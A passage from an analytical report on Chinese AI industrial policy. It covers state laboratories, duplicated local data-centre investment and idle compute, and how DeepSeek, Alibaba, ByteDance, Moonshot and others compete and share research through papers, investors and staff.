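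The state fund got better terms than the other new investors. It invested in DeepSeek directly and kept its voting rights, while the others had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and a five-year lock-up, according to a report by The Information cited in Emirates 24/7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*. But at a valuation above $50 billion, the fund's 1 billion yuan buys about 0.3% of the company, too little to decide any vote. The stake may still give officials a closer view of what DeepSeek is doing.

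### Could a state laboratory lead a national project?

Beijing could also build a project around one of its own laboratories. Five of them have worked on large models or AGI.

| Laboratory | Founded | Main backers | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang Lab, Hangzhou | 2017 | Zhejiang province, Zhejiang University, Alibaba | Computing and applied research |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | 2018 | Guangdong and Shenzhen governments | Computing and networks |
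| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | 2018 | Science ministry, city of Beijing | Large models |
| Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) | 2020 | City of Beijing, science and education ministries | AGI |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2020 | City of Shanghai | Large models, AI for science, safety testing |

In 2021 these laboratories were near the front of Chinese AI. Peng Cheng helped Huawei train PanGu-α, a model with 200 billion parameters, or weights, on about 2,000 Ascend chips. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. BAAI's Wu Dao 2.0 had 1.75 trillion but used only some of them at a time, so comparing its total with GPT-3's exaggerates its scale.

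Private firms have since overtaken them, partly with the same people. Tang Jie, who led the work on Wu Dao, also co-founded Zhipu, now one of the leading private developers. The clearest sign of the change is that Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1, a large scientific model released in July 2025, from the published weights of Alibaba's Qwen3. The laboratory then did a great deal of further training on scientific data.

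The laboratories have also moved towards work that the firms neglect. Shanghai AI Laboratory plays a significant role in testing models and, according to the city's science commission, STCSM, runs a programme that teams scientists with AI researchers. Zhejiang Lab helped launch a dozen satellites carrying AI computers in 2025. BIGAI has the most relevant mandate, which Jamestown Foundation describes as building "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of a human. But its director, the computer vision researcher Song-Chun Zhu, has long argued that large language models are the wrong way to build such agents. Putting BIGAI in charge of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's researchers would therefore require either changing its programme or abandoning theirs.

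None of the five looks able to build a frontier model better than the private firms can. One could still host a joint effort, because companies might be more willing to send chips and people to a state laboratory than to a competitor. Peng Cheng has worked with both Huawei and Baidu on large models. Under the Five-Year Plan, national laboratories lead major state research tasks and try out new ways of organising research. But the plan also calls for leading technology companies to head "innovation consortia" of firms and universities. This arrangement is closer to *AI 2027*, in which a private company, DeepCent, absorbs everyone else.

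### One project or several?

Analysts disagree about what these documents show. Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI has moved from a distant research goal to an explicit national one. He traces this shift from the State Council's 2017 AI plan through local programmes in Beijing, Anhui and Shanghai to AI Plus. In his view, adoption and frontier research support each other, so Beijing's attention to phones and factories is consistent with pursuing AGI. He describes the overall effort as a "single, state-directed project".

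Johnson's October 2025 essay also forecast more prescriptive targets in the short run for compute, model capability and the use of agents. The Five-Year Plan's headline indicators, released five months later, included none of these. The factory plan did set numerical targets for models and agents, so Johnson was partly right, but those targets concern industrial use. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited DigiChina's forum, notes that the government's annual work report for 2026 didn't mention AGI, and that the Five-Year Plan's Chinese term for it can also mean "general-purpose AI".

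His evidence also shows local governments backing different ideas of what AGI is. The city of Beijing's 2023 measures looked for new paths through robots and brain-inspired systems, while Shanghai's 2025 programme had five separate branches. American Affairs describes similar variety among researchers and companies. The heads of Moonshot and Zhipu want to reach AGI by scaling up language models, others expect it to come from machines that learn in the physical world, and a third and perhaps more influential group treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. On this account, the central government supports all of these approaches because it hasn't chosen among them.

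Haiqing Yu calls Beijing's approach "managed pluralism". In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) starts from an official slogan: the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The stage consists of electricity, data centres, Chinese chips and trained people. Firms compete on it, and the state makes some choices much cheaper than others. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management gives DigiChina examples. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Zhipu adapted its models to such chips before the Five-Year Plan was final because it wanted public contracts.

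The documents fit Yu's account of the model developers better than Johnson's. The Five-Year Plan gives leading companies in state research projects more freedom to choose their technical approach and partners and to decide how to divide the money. But Johnson is right about many of the resources that developers depend on. Beijing is taking firmer control of research grants, chip investment and the siting of data centres, all of which a national project would need. If Xi decided to merge the laboratories, he would start with more of the necessary controls in place than he had in 2022.

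Public plans are also unlikely to reveal a secret project, so the lack of any mention of a merger is only weak evidence against one. Their support for open-source models is stronger evidence, since a project hidden from American spies would presumably stop publishing its work. The closest they come to pooling is a passage in EUCLERA's text that promises a "task-oriented, flexibly authorized, and cross-domain collaborative organizational model" for developing algorithms. This could describe anything from a grant scheme to a joint laboratory. It would bind Alibaba or DeepSeek only if a ministry followed it with rules on who must take part and what they must hand over.

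## Why do provinces and cities duplicate one another's AI investments?

When Beijing makes an industry a priority, local governments write most of the policies that follow. Chinese governments issued about 768,000 industrial policy documents between 2000 and 2022. Provinces wrote 45% of them, cities 39% and the central government 13%, according to *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Cash subsidies appear in 48% of the cities' documents and 25% of the central government's. Because hundreds of cities respond to the same announcement, many of them fund the same things.

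The duplication starts with a central document such as AI Plus. The Party manages the careers of officials at every level and often moves city leaders between posts, so a leader who wants promotion needs results that superiors can see before the next move, such as a new data centre or a promising AI company. To get one, the city offers land, cheap electricity, subsidies and investment.

Companies also have reason to build before they have customers, because the next local leader may withdraw an offer of government money or give it to a competitor, according to Pekingnology's *Lan Xiaohuan on China's Local Government Competition and Overcapacity*. Lan, an economist, adds that a local government may invest in an industry that doesn't suit its region because following Beijing's lead is politically safe.

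Cities also want the tax revenue and jobs that companies bring, even when the country would do better if cities specialised. *Decentralized Industrial Policy*, by Chen, Liu and Song, uses data on trade between provinces to compare local and national interests. It finds that the nation may gain from promoting industries that supply many others, while a province gains from making what it now buys from elsewhere. In AI, when a province's firms rent computing from a neighbouring province, money leaves. The province can keep that money by building its own data centre, even if half of the neighbour's capacity is unused.

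### What millions of policy documents show

To measure how industrial policies spread, *Decoding China's Industrial Policies* (Fang, Li and Lu, 2025) used language models to read three million government documents. For each city, industry and year, it recorded whether the city had a policy to promote that industry. On average, a city targeted about 7% of industries in a given year.

Cities tended to choose the industries their provincial government had chosen, and to a lesser extent those Beijing had. The link between city and central choices was mostly too weak to detect before 2013, the year after Xi took power, but clearly positive from then on. Cities followed their superiors more closely if they were poorer, if their province had more cities whose leaders were competing for promotion, or if their own leaders had few personal ties to higher officials. New leaders also tended to promote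 industries they had supported in their previous city.

Fang and colleagues ranked cities by how early each had started to support an industry. Late adopters attracted less new capital, and the firms that came were smaller. Firms in these cities gained less revenue and profit from the policies, and some lost money. Late adopters were also less likely to choose industries they already specialised in, and they relied more on cash and cheap land and less on research support.

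The paper calls these results descriptive because it can't rule out other causes. For example, a city that enters late also joins a more mature industry, where returns may have fallen for everyone.

*Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) helps explain why officials behave this way. It traces 115,679 policies of all kinds across China's prefectures, the level of government that covers a city and its surroundings, from 2004 to 2020. Most policies began locally, but the share that Beijing had started or endorsed rose from about 30% before 2013 to 42% afterwards. The number of prefectures that a typical central policy reached within three years also nearly tripled, from about ten.

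They also scored each prefecture on compliance. For each central policy a prefecture carried out, they divided the number of prefectures that eventually adopted it by that prefecture's position in the order of adoption, then averaged the results. If 100 prefectures adopt a policy, the second to do so scores 50 and the fiftieth scores 2. They calculated a second score in the same way for policies that began locally.

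Before 2013, leaders with a local innovation score one standard deviation higher were 8.2% more likely to be promoted, and compliance made no difference. After 2013, innovation no longer made a difference, and leaders with a compliance score one standard deviation higher were 7.8% more likely to be promoted. The pattern holds after controlling for local economic growth. These are correlations, but they suggest that officials now have the best chance of promotion if they adopt Beijing's priorities early, whether or not those priorities suit the place.

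The two studies seem to conflict on copying. Luo and colleagues found that leaders competing for the same promotions copy each other's home-grown policies slightly less, because a success would improve the rival's record. The effect disappears when the idea comes from Beijing, since no rival gets the credit. AI is one of Beijing's priorities, so cities can all adopt it without helping their rivals. Both datasets end before the boom in AI data centres, so the studies explain the incentives behind the boom but don't measure it.

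### Vouchers, funds and stakes

Compute vouchers, which typically cover 30% to 60% of a firm's bill for renting AI chips, show how quickly a local policy can spread once Beijing approves it. The NDRC encouraged them in December 2023, and at least seven cities and provinces now offer them, according to American Affairs.

| City | Share of the bill covered | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 30% or 40% | Higher rate for Chinese-made compute |
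| Shenzhen | 50% or up to 60% | Higher rate for start-ups |
| Hangzhou | Up to 60% | As much as $1.1 million per voucher |
| Shanghai | 80% | Applies to training fees |

Hangzhou's largest voucher offer is more than five times the standard $140,000 to $200,000. Cities use vouchers partly to draw firms to local data centres, so a city that also paid to build the data centre is subsidising it twice.

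Local governments also invest through guidance funds, which use public money to attract other investors and steer them towards favoured industries. Hangzhou is developing a $13 billion fund for AI, from chips to applications. That is more than one and a half times the size of the national AI fund.

Much less prominent cities do the same on a smaller scale. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, made AI a core industry in its plan for 2026 to 2028. It subsidizes computing and electricity and has set up a 2-billion-yuan guidance fund (Zhang and Xu, 2026). The fund has already invested 1.085 billion yuan, mainly in power and computing infrastructure.

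Local governments also back competing model developers, sometimes in other provinces. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes local governments racing to claim credit for the next DeepSeek and gives the example of Zhipu, a Beijing company that raised $257 million in a series of state-backed investments reported in March 2025. Lin also cites Anhui's AI plan, which gives regional competition as the reason for the province's investments. These stakes would complicate a merger of the laboratories, because a local government that had paid to build up one company would have little reason to want another to absorb it.

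### How much of the computing capacity was idle?

By March 2023, more than 30 cities were building or planning AI computing centres, according to MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* reports that developers announced more than 500 projects over the next two years and finished at least 150. Local media said that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle.

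In a July 2025 Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025), four sources said that data centres were using only about 20% to 30% of their capacity. State investment in these centres had risen from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, according to procurement documents. One project manager said that investors and local governments had expected the state and its companies to be the customers, and had built without checking what the market needed.

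A year later, MIIT gave a much higher figure, 71.4% for June 2026. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) calls this the "overall utilization rate" of computing facilities, but CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power, Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls it the rack utilization rate. Racks are the cabinets that hold servers, so the figure apparently measures how much rack space is in use, not how heavily the chips are used. It also covers all computing facilities, including ordinary data centres with few AI chips.

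The ministry's figure could therefore be correct even if the sources' estimates for 2025 still held. If 71.4% of racks were in use and the chips in them were busy 40% of the time, only about 29% of the capacity would be doing any work. In October 2024, The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reported a government estimate that privately held servers were using less than 5% of their central processors' capacity, but that estimate is weak evidence about the use of AI chips because it measures ordinary processors.

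Some of the idle capacity has probably come into use since 2025. In early 2024, Chinese AI models processed about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. By March 2026, the daily figure was more than 140 trillion, according to *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a report on AI computing from CAICT, a think tank under MIIT. But CAICT also says that China's computing supply is scattered across many owners and regions and is hard to match with demand. New demand can therefore fill the large cloud companies' machines while a city's own data centre stays half empty.

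High utilization doesn't make a data centre useful for building frontier models either. Xinhua's example of a successful local centre, in the small mountain city of Lichuan in Hubei, has a utilization rate above 80%. Its capacity is 150 petaflops, or 150 quadrillion calculations a second. That equals about 150 H100s at the precision usual in training, or fewer if the official figure assumes a less precise number format. The centre serves tourism, local government and a satellite company.

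### Did Beijing change what local governments build?

Beijing saw the problem early. In an article for a Party journal, Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, warned local governments against "blind and disorderly" construction. In early 2025, the NDRC began a national review of data centres. It tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. It also wanted to require new projects to have a contract with a buyer and a minimum rate of use, according to a Reuters source.

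Developers cancelled more than 100 projects in the 18 months before July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Most of that period came before the new rules, so the rules can't explain all the cancellations. Many local governments had probably concluded for themselves that they wouldn't get their money back.

In July 2025, Xi criticised officials for all choosing the same few projects: AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He asked whether every province had to develop these industries. But a month later the AI Plus initiative set adoption targets, and an official could reasonably conclude that staying out of AI was still the riskier choice.

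The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for the "orderly construction of computing infrastructure". In DigiChina, Kendra Schaefer interprets this as an attempt to restore central control over where data centres go. By July 2026, according to China Electronics News (2026), MIIT was steering large facilities towards the eight national hubs while encouraging localities to build "as needed". The ministry was also setting up an automated system to monitor computing capacity nationwide. The phrase "as needed" leaves local officials plenty of discretion, since they help decide what their city needs.

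Construction did not slow down. China had 788 EFLOPS (quintillion calculations a second) of AI computing capacity in June 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025). A year later it had 2,185 EFLOPS, an increase of 177%, though part of this may come from better chips. MIIT also counted 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each, which are large enough to matter for training.

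AI computing capacity appears to be concentrated in the places Beijing prefers, but the evidence doesn't show how much has changed. The eight hubs held almost 90% of this capacity in June 2026, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). But some hubs are whole regions, such as the Yangtze Delta, where many cities can still build the same thing. Jiangsu, one province in that region, had 284 data centres operating at the end of 2025, according to Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). In the first half of 2025, most of the state investment that Reuters found was going to Xinjiang, which isn't a hub.

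Outside data centres, provinces have specialised to some extent. Anhui makes memory and other chips, while Hubei is strong in optical equipment. American Affairs argues that these roles grew out of the provinces' existing industries and resources, without instructions from the central government. But the places with the most money, Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, still all aim for "global AI competitiveness" in their plans for 2026 to 2030.

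Beijing has therefore been better at restricting small data centres than at changing what officials want. Its greater control over officials' careers since 2013 may have made the duplication worse, because it rewards hundreds of cities for responding quickly to the same instruction. Luo and colleagues estimate that centralization has hurt China more through badly matched policies than it has helped by spreading good ones.

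### Can duplication be worth the waste?

Solar panels and electric vehicles are the usual examples of wasteful investment that proved worthwhile. Chinese factories can make 1,000 gigawatts of solar panels a year, according to Jeremy Wallace, a China scholar writing in DigiChina. China installed a record 315 gigawatts in 2025, less than a third of that capacity. Wallace still thinks the "huge mess" of green technology might save the world.

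Electric vehicles have also done well. Chinese factories made 1.624 million new energy vehicles, a category that includes plug-in hybrids, in June 2026, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Industrial Production Operation in June 2026* (2026). That was 29.4% more than a year earlier and more than half of all vehicles made that month. Exports of all vehicles rose 65.3% in the first half of the year, to 5.1 million. But in July regulators were still telling carmakers to resist "irrational competition," according to the newspaper of the National Bureau of Statistics (2026).

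China might have produced the same cars with fewer companies and factories and less public money. Chen and Tang, in an article excerpted in The East is Read's *When China's Industrial Policy Works*, argue that divided authority held the car industry back because no agency was strong enough to coordinate technology transfer or align carmakers with suppliers and researchers. High-speed rail had such an agency in the Ministry of Railways. Their criticism is strongest where the main task is to absorb foreign technology. Rivalry may be more useful when nobody knows which design will win, which is closer to the situation in AI.

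Supporters of the data centre boom also see a use for its spare capacity. Sixth Tone compares it to "dark fiber", the optical cable that telephone companies laid before they had customers for it. New firms can rent the idle machines cheaply, and a centre in Zhengzhou has reportedly given local companies free vouchers. But unlike cable, which keeps its value for decades, AI chips fall behind newer models within a few years.

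The case for local funding is weaker for model developers. DeepSeek, the most famous of them, grew without it, though local money helped Zhipu, a serious competitor, survive.

AI also differs from cars and solar panels because excess data centres waste advanced chips as well as money, and American export controls have made those chips scarce. Excess car factories waste money and materials that China can replace, but DeepSeek or Alibaba can't use a chip that sits idle in a municipal data centre. This waste is the best argument for pooling chips that the local boom provides.

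How much computing power pooling would recover depends on which chips are idle. Many local centres mix Nvidia and Huawei chips that are hard to use together, and small centres like Lichuan's would add little to a large training run. The most useful chips are in big facilities, where frontier firms and cloud companies are most likely to be using them already.

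## How do China's leading AI firms compete, and what do they share?

At least a dozen Chinese companies train large general-purpose models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei are big technology companies with many other businesses. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun are younger and do little besides AI. The phone and car maker Xiaomi, the delivery company Meituan and the video app company Kuaishou have also started training such models. These companies compete hard enough to hurt one another, but they already share a good deal without an order from Beijing like the one in *AI 2027*.

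### The field in late 2026

| Firm | Owners | Money and chips | Latest main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Public shareholders | Profits from e-commerce and cloud services; its own data centres and T-Head chips | Qwen4-Max, November 2026 (closed) |
| ByteDance | Founders, staff and private investors | Profits from TikTok and other apps; more than 200 billion yuan of capital spending planned for 2026 | Doubao 2.1 Pro, updated September 2026 (closed) |
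| Tencent | Public shareholders | Profits from games and WeChat; its own data centres | Hunyuan 4, November 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng, with minority investors | Hedge fund profits at first, then about 155 billion yuan from two funding rounds in 2026 | V4.1-Flash, October 2026 (open) |
| Moonshot | Founders and investors, including Alibaba and Tencent | More than $5.5 billion from investors; short of computing capacity | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 (open) |

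ByteDance's planned capital spending for 2026 is about $30 billion, more than three times the total capital of the national AI fund. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reported that the plan had grown by at least a quarter since late 2025, partly because memory chips cost more, and that Chinese chips would get a larger share. The spending has not yet produced a leading language model. ByteDance released Doubao 2.1 in June, but version 2.2, planned for August, had still not appeared in early December, according to *豆包死磕“10万亿”*, an article in TMTPost's Chinese edition (钛媒体). The company has reorganised its model team, Seed, and reportedly plans a 5-trillion-parameter model, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026).

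By contrast, demand for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, strained the company's computing capacity, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same 3-trillion-parameter model with further training. It outscored Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, which made K3.1 Pro the best model that anyone could download.

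Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max 12 days later and said it beat K3.1 Pro on coding. But in Alibaba's own charts, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, while Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2, according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, points out that Qwen4-Max came first on only 4 of the 16 tests Alibaba published. Alibaba has made AGI its main goal and wants to build 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032, according to Сизов (2026), in *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*.

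Zhipu, which develops the GLM-5 models, and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. StepFun has raised money from Tencent and Shanghai's state investors. Baidu develops the Ernie models and designs its own AI chips. Huawei develops the PanGu models but matters more to the other firms as a chipmaker.

### Price cuts, poaching and listings

The Chinese word for this kind of rivalry is *neijuan*, or involution, meaning competition so intense that it destroys profits without adding much value. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices within days. The price cuts badly hurt mid-sized developers, as Lin describes. ByteDance could pay for a nearly free model out of its advertising revenue, but start-ups that relied on selling access to their models had no such revenue to fall back on.

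Two years later, in May 2026, DeepSeek made a 75% price cut on its V4-Pro model permanent, and Lin expected its rivals to make fresh cuts. Alibaba did charge less for Qwen4-Max than for its predecessor, by 25% for ordinary input and 70% for input that its servers had recently processed. However, this may not be a price war, because the new model also needs less computation. According to the Korean post, Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion of its parameters for each token, compared with 95 billion in the earlier model. That is also a reduction of about 25%, so the price of ordinary input fell roughly in line with the computation it requires. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a firm is selling below cost or has found a cheaper way to run its model.

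The firms also compete for researchers. Lin notes that China's frontier AI companies are all within a two-hour flight of one another, and that some, including ByteDance and Tencent, have hired from rivals, sometimes with offers worth millions. ByteDance's Seed team has grown to about 1,000 people, according to ITBear's *字节Seed团队扩至约千人 曾妍参与视频生成研发* (2026). Its senior recruits included Wu Yonghui from Google and Zhou Chang, who had led technical work on Alibaba's Qwen.

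Poaching can spread knowledge that firms never publish, such as which designs failed. Luo Fuli, for example, worked on DeepSeek-V2 before joining Xiaomi in 2025. A year later, Xiaomi had one of the strongest open models in the world. Hiring one researcher can't explain that, but Xiaomi's progress shows how quickly a newcomer can catch up when it can hire experienced people.

A company that hires a rival's researcher may not follow that researcher's advice. Zhou left ByteDance in November 2026, and 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图* presents the departure as the end of a dispute over technical direction that ByteDance's home-grown staff won. If the account is right, Zhou brought knowledge from Alibaba but could not persuade ByteDance to act on it. If Beijing merged researchers into one laboratory, they would have similar disputes, with more at stake.

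Moonshot has filed confidentially to raise $3 billion in Hong Kong, when it was valued at $50 billion, less than either DeepSeek or Zhipu. It has also considered listing in Shanghai at the same time because it needs cash and many companies are already waiting to list in Hong Kong, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*. Each public listing makes it more awkward for AI firms to pool resources. A listed company would have to explain to its shareholders why it was giving chips or research to a competitor, and sharing them would probably lower its share price.

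### Rivals with the same owners

Alibaba competes with Moonshot and also owns part of it. By early 2024 it had bought about 36% of the company, though later funding rounds have reduced that share. It reportedly paid partly in credits for its cloud service, which also made it a supplier to Moonshot.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also share five investors: Tencent, Meituan, the state-owned telephone company China Mobile, and the investment firms IDG Capital and CPE. All five joined DeepSeek's second funding round, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reconstructed from company records in November. The round valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion).

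These stakes are small. The new investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a single partnership. Tencent, one of the two largest contributors, put in about 9.6% of the partnership's money, which gives it about 1.7% of the company. Including the shares it bought in June, Tencent probably owns around 4%. The June shares carry no votes, and Liang kept control of the company in that round (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Tencent therefore can't make DeepSeek share its research with anyone.

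Common owners could still make a merger easier to negotiate. An investor with shares in both DeepSeek and Moonshot would keep a stake in the combined company and lose less if one absorbed the other. But there is no sign that these investors have asked the two companies to exchange chips or unpublished models. Tencent and Meituan would also have to consider their own models.

According to 王 (2026), in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*, Zhu Wenjia, who oversees the later stages of model training at ByteDance, said in a speech on 5 December that the company had not invested in any other developer of general models because it wanted to concentrate its resources on its own models. Zhu argued that developers can find out what the largest models are capable of only by concentrating chips and data. This is also the argument for a national project, but Zhu used it to justify concentrating resources within ByteDance.

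The firms also offer one another's models to customers. Alibaba's cloud provides models from DeepSeek and Moonshot alongside Qwen, and in February 2025 Tencent put DeepSeek's R1 model into its own chatbot, Yuanbao. This is closer to trade than to pooling, because each firm gives up only what it is willing to sell. Moonshot has also been in talks with the American companies Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3 in return for a share of the revenue.

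### How an idea passed from ByteDance to DeepSeek

Publication is the most important way the firms share ideas, as one technique shows. A language model consists of dozens of layers. Each layer takes a long list of numbers, *x*, performs a calculation, *F*, and passes *x* + *F*(*x*) to the next layer. This addition, called a residual connection, lets information pass through many layers without getting lost, but all the information has to fit into one list.

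In late 2024, ByteDance researchers published Hyper-Connections, which replaces the single list with several parallel ones. At every layer, a small matrix of learned numbers determines how much of each list flows into the others. Hyper-Connections reports that this made a mixture-of-experts model learn 1.8 times as fast. Nearly all large Chinese models are now of this type, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

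The method had a weakness at large scale. The lists pass through one matrix after another, so small distortions multiply. If each of 60 layers enlarged the numbers by 10%, they would end up about 300 times too big, and training could collapse.

DeepSeek published a solution around the end of 2025. Its version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), allows only matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each add up to 1. Such a matrix can only average the lists, which never makes the largest number larger. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so this holds however many layers the model has.

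DeepSeek then used the technique in its flagship model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, lists mHC first among the changes since V3. The report was public by 28 April 2026, the access date *DashAttention* (2026) gives for it. DeepSeek had improved a rival's idea and put it in its best model about a year and a half after ByteDance's paper. Public work on the technique has continued, and in November *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) cited DeepSeek's version along with others that replace its constraint or apply the method to different problems.

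DeepSeek-V4 also borrows from Moonshot. DeepSeek trained it with Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's weights that the American researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Moonshot showed in a February 2025 paper that Muon works for large language models, and DeepSeek's report cites that paper.

Other companies also draw on DeepSeek's ideas. In 2025 DeepSeek published a form of sparse attention in which a small component called an indexer selects the relevant earlier parts of a text, so the model needn't compare every token with every other. Zhipu adopted the design in GLM-5. Its later GLM-5.2 saves more computation by sharing one indexer across every four sparse-attention layers, as *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) notes. Meituan's *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) cites both DeepSeek and Zhipu, and Kuaishou's *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) cites DeepSeek,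 Moonshot and Xiaomi. These citations show that the companies' researchers read their rivals' papers, though they don't prove that the companies use the methods.

The firms share some software. In 2024, ByteDance released veRL, a program that gets more reinforcement learning out of the same chips. According to Zhu, few people noticed it at first, but it has become one of the standard free tools for this kind of training.

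### What publication leaves out

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu share their work more openly than *AI 2027* predicted, publishing the finished weights of major models for anyone to download. American companies can download them too, so open publication gives China no advantage that its rivals lack. In the scenario, the collective exchanges ideas among a few approved partners and keeps its work secret from American companies.

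Published weights also reach rivals only after the developer has finished the model, whereas members of a collective would see it during training. Zhu said that ByteDance's unreleased models had improved quickly in pretraining this year, but nobody at DeepSeek or Alibaba can check that or learn how ByteDance did it.

Training data may be the biggest gap. Zhu cited an industry estimate that the leading American laboratories pretrain on close to 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies use. At least half of those tokens may be synthetic, meaning that other models wrote them. Zhu estimated that a company would have to generate 1,000 trillion synthetic tokens to get 100 trillion good enough to use. When several companies do this separately, each pays for the computation. A shared collection would spare them some of that cost, and published weights can't replace it.

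A company could instead train on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation. Zhu said ByteDance avoids this because developers can then no longer tell whether their own pretraining was any good. Adding a few trillion tokens of good distilled data late in training raises a model's scores quickly, but it doesn't teach the developers how to make the next model. An official order to hand over finished models would have the same drawback. Sharing data, training records and test results would be more useful, but companies have more reason to protect these.

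Failed experiments are also missing from the public record. DeepSeek's papers describe the constraint that stabilised Hyper-Connections, but probably not every alternative its researchers tried and abandoned. Another company may tie up many chips repeating the same failures. Researchers who change jobs spread some of this knowledge, though unevenly and often years late. The state could require firms to report their failures, but officials would struggle to tell when a report was incomplete.

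### If the best models close

By keeping Qwen4-Max closed, Alibaba has returned to its old practice for the Max line after one exception. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, was the first Max model with open weights, according to the Korean post. The decision is therefore less of a break than Stan's contrast with earlier Qwen flagships suggests. Alibaba still plans to release smaller versions of the new model, as Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported.

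Chinese companies have had commercial reasons to publish their models. Brookings explains that a free model attracts developers, and the company can then sell them services built around it. Companies have less reason to publish a model that customers would pay for directly, because any competing cloud company can host an open model and charge less. Safety may also affect what companies publish. Several incidents in 2026 raised concerns about the use of open models in cyberattacks, and Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have all added safeguards.

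Withholding a model's weights would stop rivals from running, studying or adapting it, but most ideas would still spread. The transfer from ByteDance to DeepSeek depended on a paper rather than on downloaded weights. Competitors can learn even from the Qwen4-Max announcement that Alibaba redesigned its attention mechanism, its residual connections and the way it represents tokens as numbers. Sharing would suffer more if companies stopped publishing technical reports, because poaching and distillation would then be the main channels left.

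A state order to share research would achieve more in a closed industry than it would now, because the companies would have more secrets, but they would also resist it more strongly. A move to closed models would be an ambiguous sign of a centralized state effort. The secret consortium in the Centre for Future Generations' "Arms race" scenario stops publishing weights, but a company might do the same to make money. If several competitors stopped publishing both papers and models at the same time, commercial motives would be a less convincing explanation.

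### Is the market consolidating without an order?

Some start-ups have stopped competing with the leading firms. In early 2025, 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, stopped training very large models and moved much of that team into a joint laboratory with Alibaba. Baichuan, another start-up, narrowed its work to medicine and built one of its medical models on Alibaba's Qwen. Open weights make this easier, because a company that can no longer afford pretraining can stay in business by adapting a competitor's model. Releasing weights therefore spreads ideas but also reduces the number of firms that develop models from scratch.

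Investors are also concentrating their money. DeepSeek's second round reportedly raised about 105.5 billion yuan, the largest venture financing for a Chinese AI company. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors include some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions and leading technology companies. Yicai Global also lists the carmaker Geely, the appliance maker Midea and the phone maker Vivo. On paper, it looks like much of Chinese industry is choosing to back one company.

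The investors' behaviour suggests that they still intend to compete with DeepSeek. Tencent helped finance DeepSeek and launched its own model, Hunyuan 4, within weeks. Meituan invested in both DeepSeek and Moonshot and still publishes research on its own models. For companies like these, a stake in DeepSeek is insurance in case their own models fall behind. ByteDance also intends to keep competing, and plans to spend about twice the amount of the record funding round in 2026.

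Newcomers have also replaced some of the firms that dropped out. Xiaomi was a minor developer in 2024, but by October 2026 its model was among those Moonshot had to beat to lead in open models. The market therefore seems to be consolidating into a handful of large groups, each with its own chips, models and investors. Beijing would then have fewer companies to bring together, but the survivors would be the richest and have the least need to merge.

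## How much control does the state have over firms' chips, people and models?

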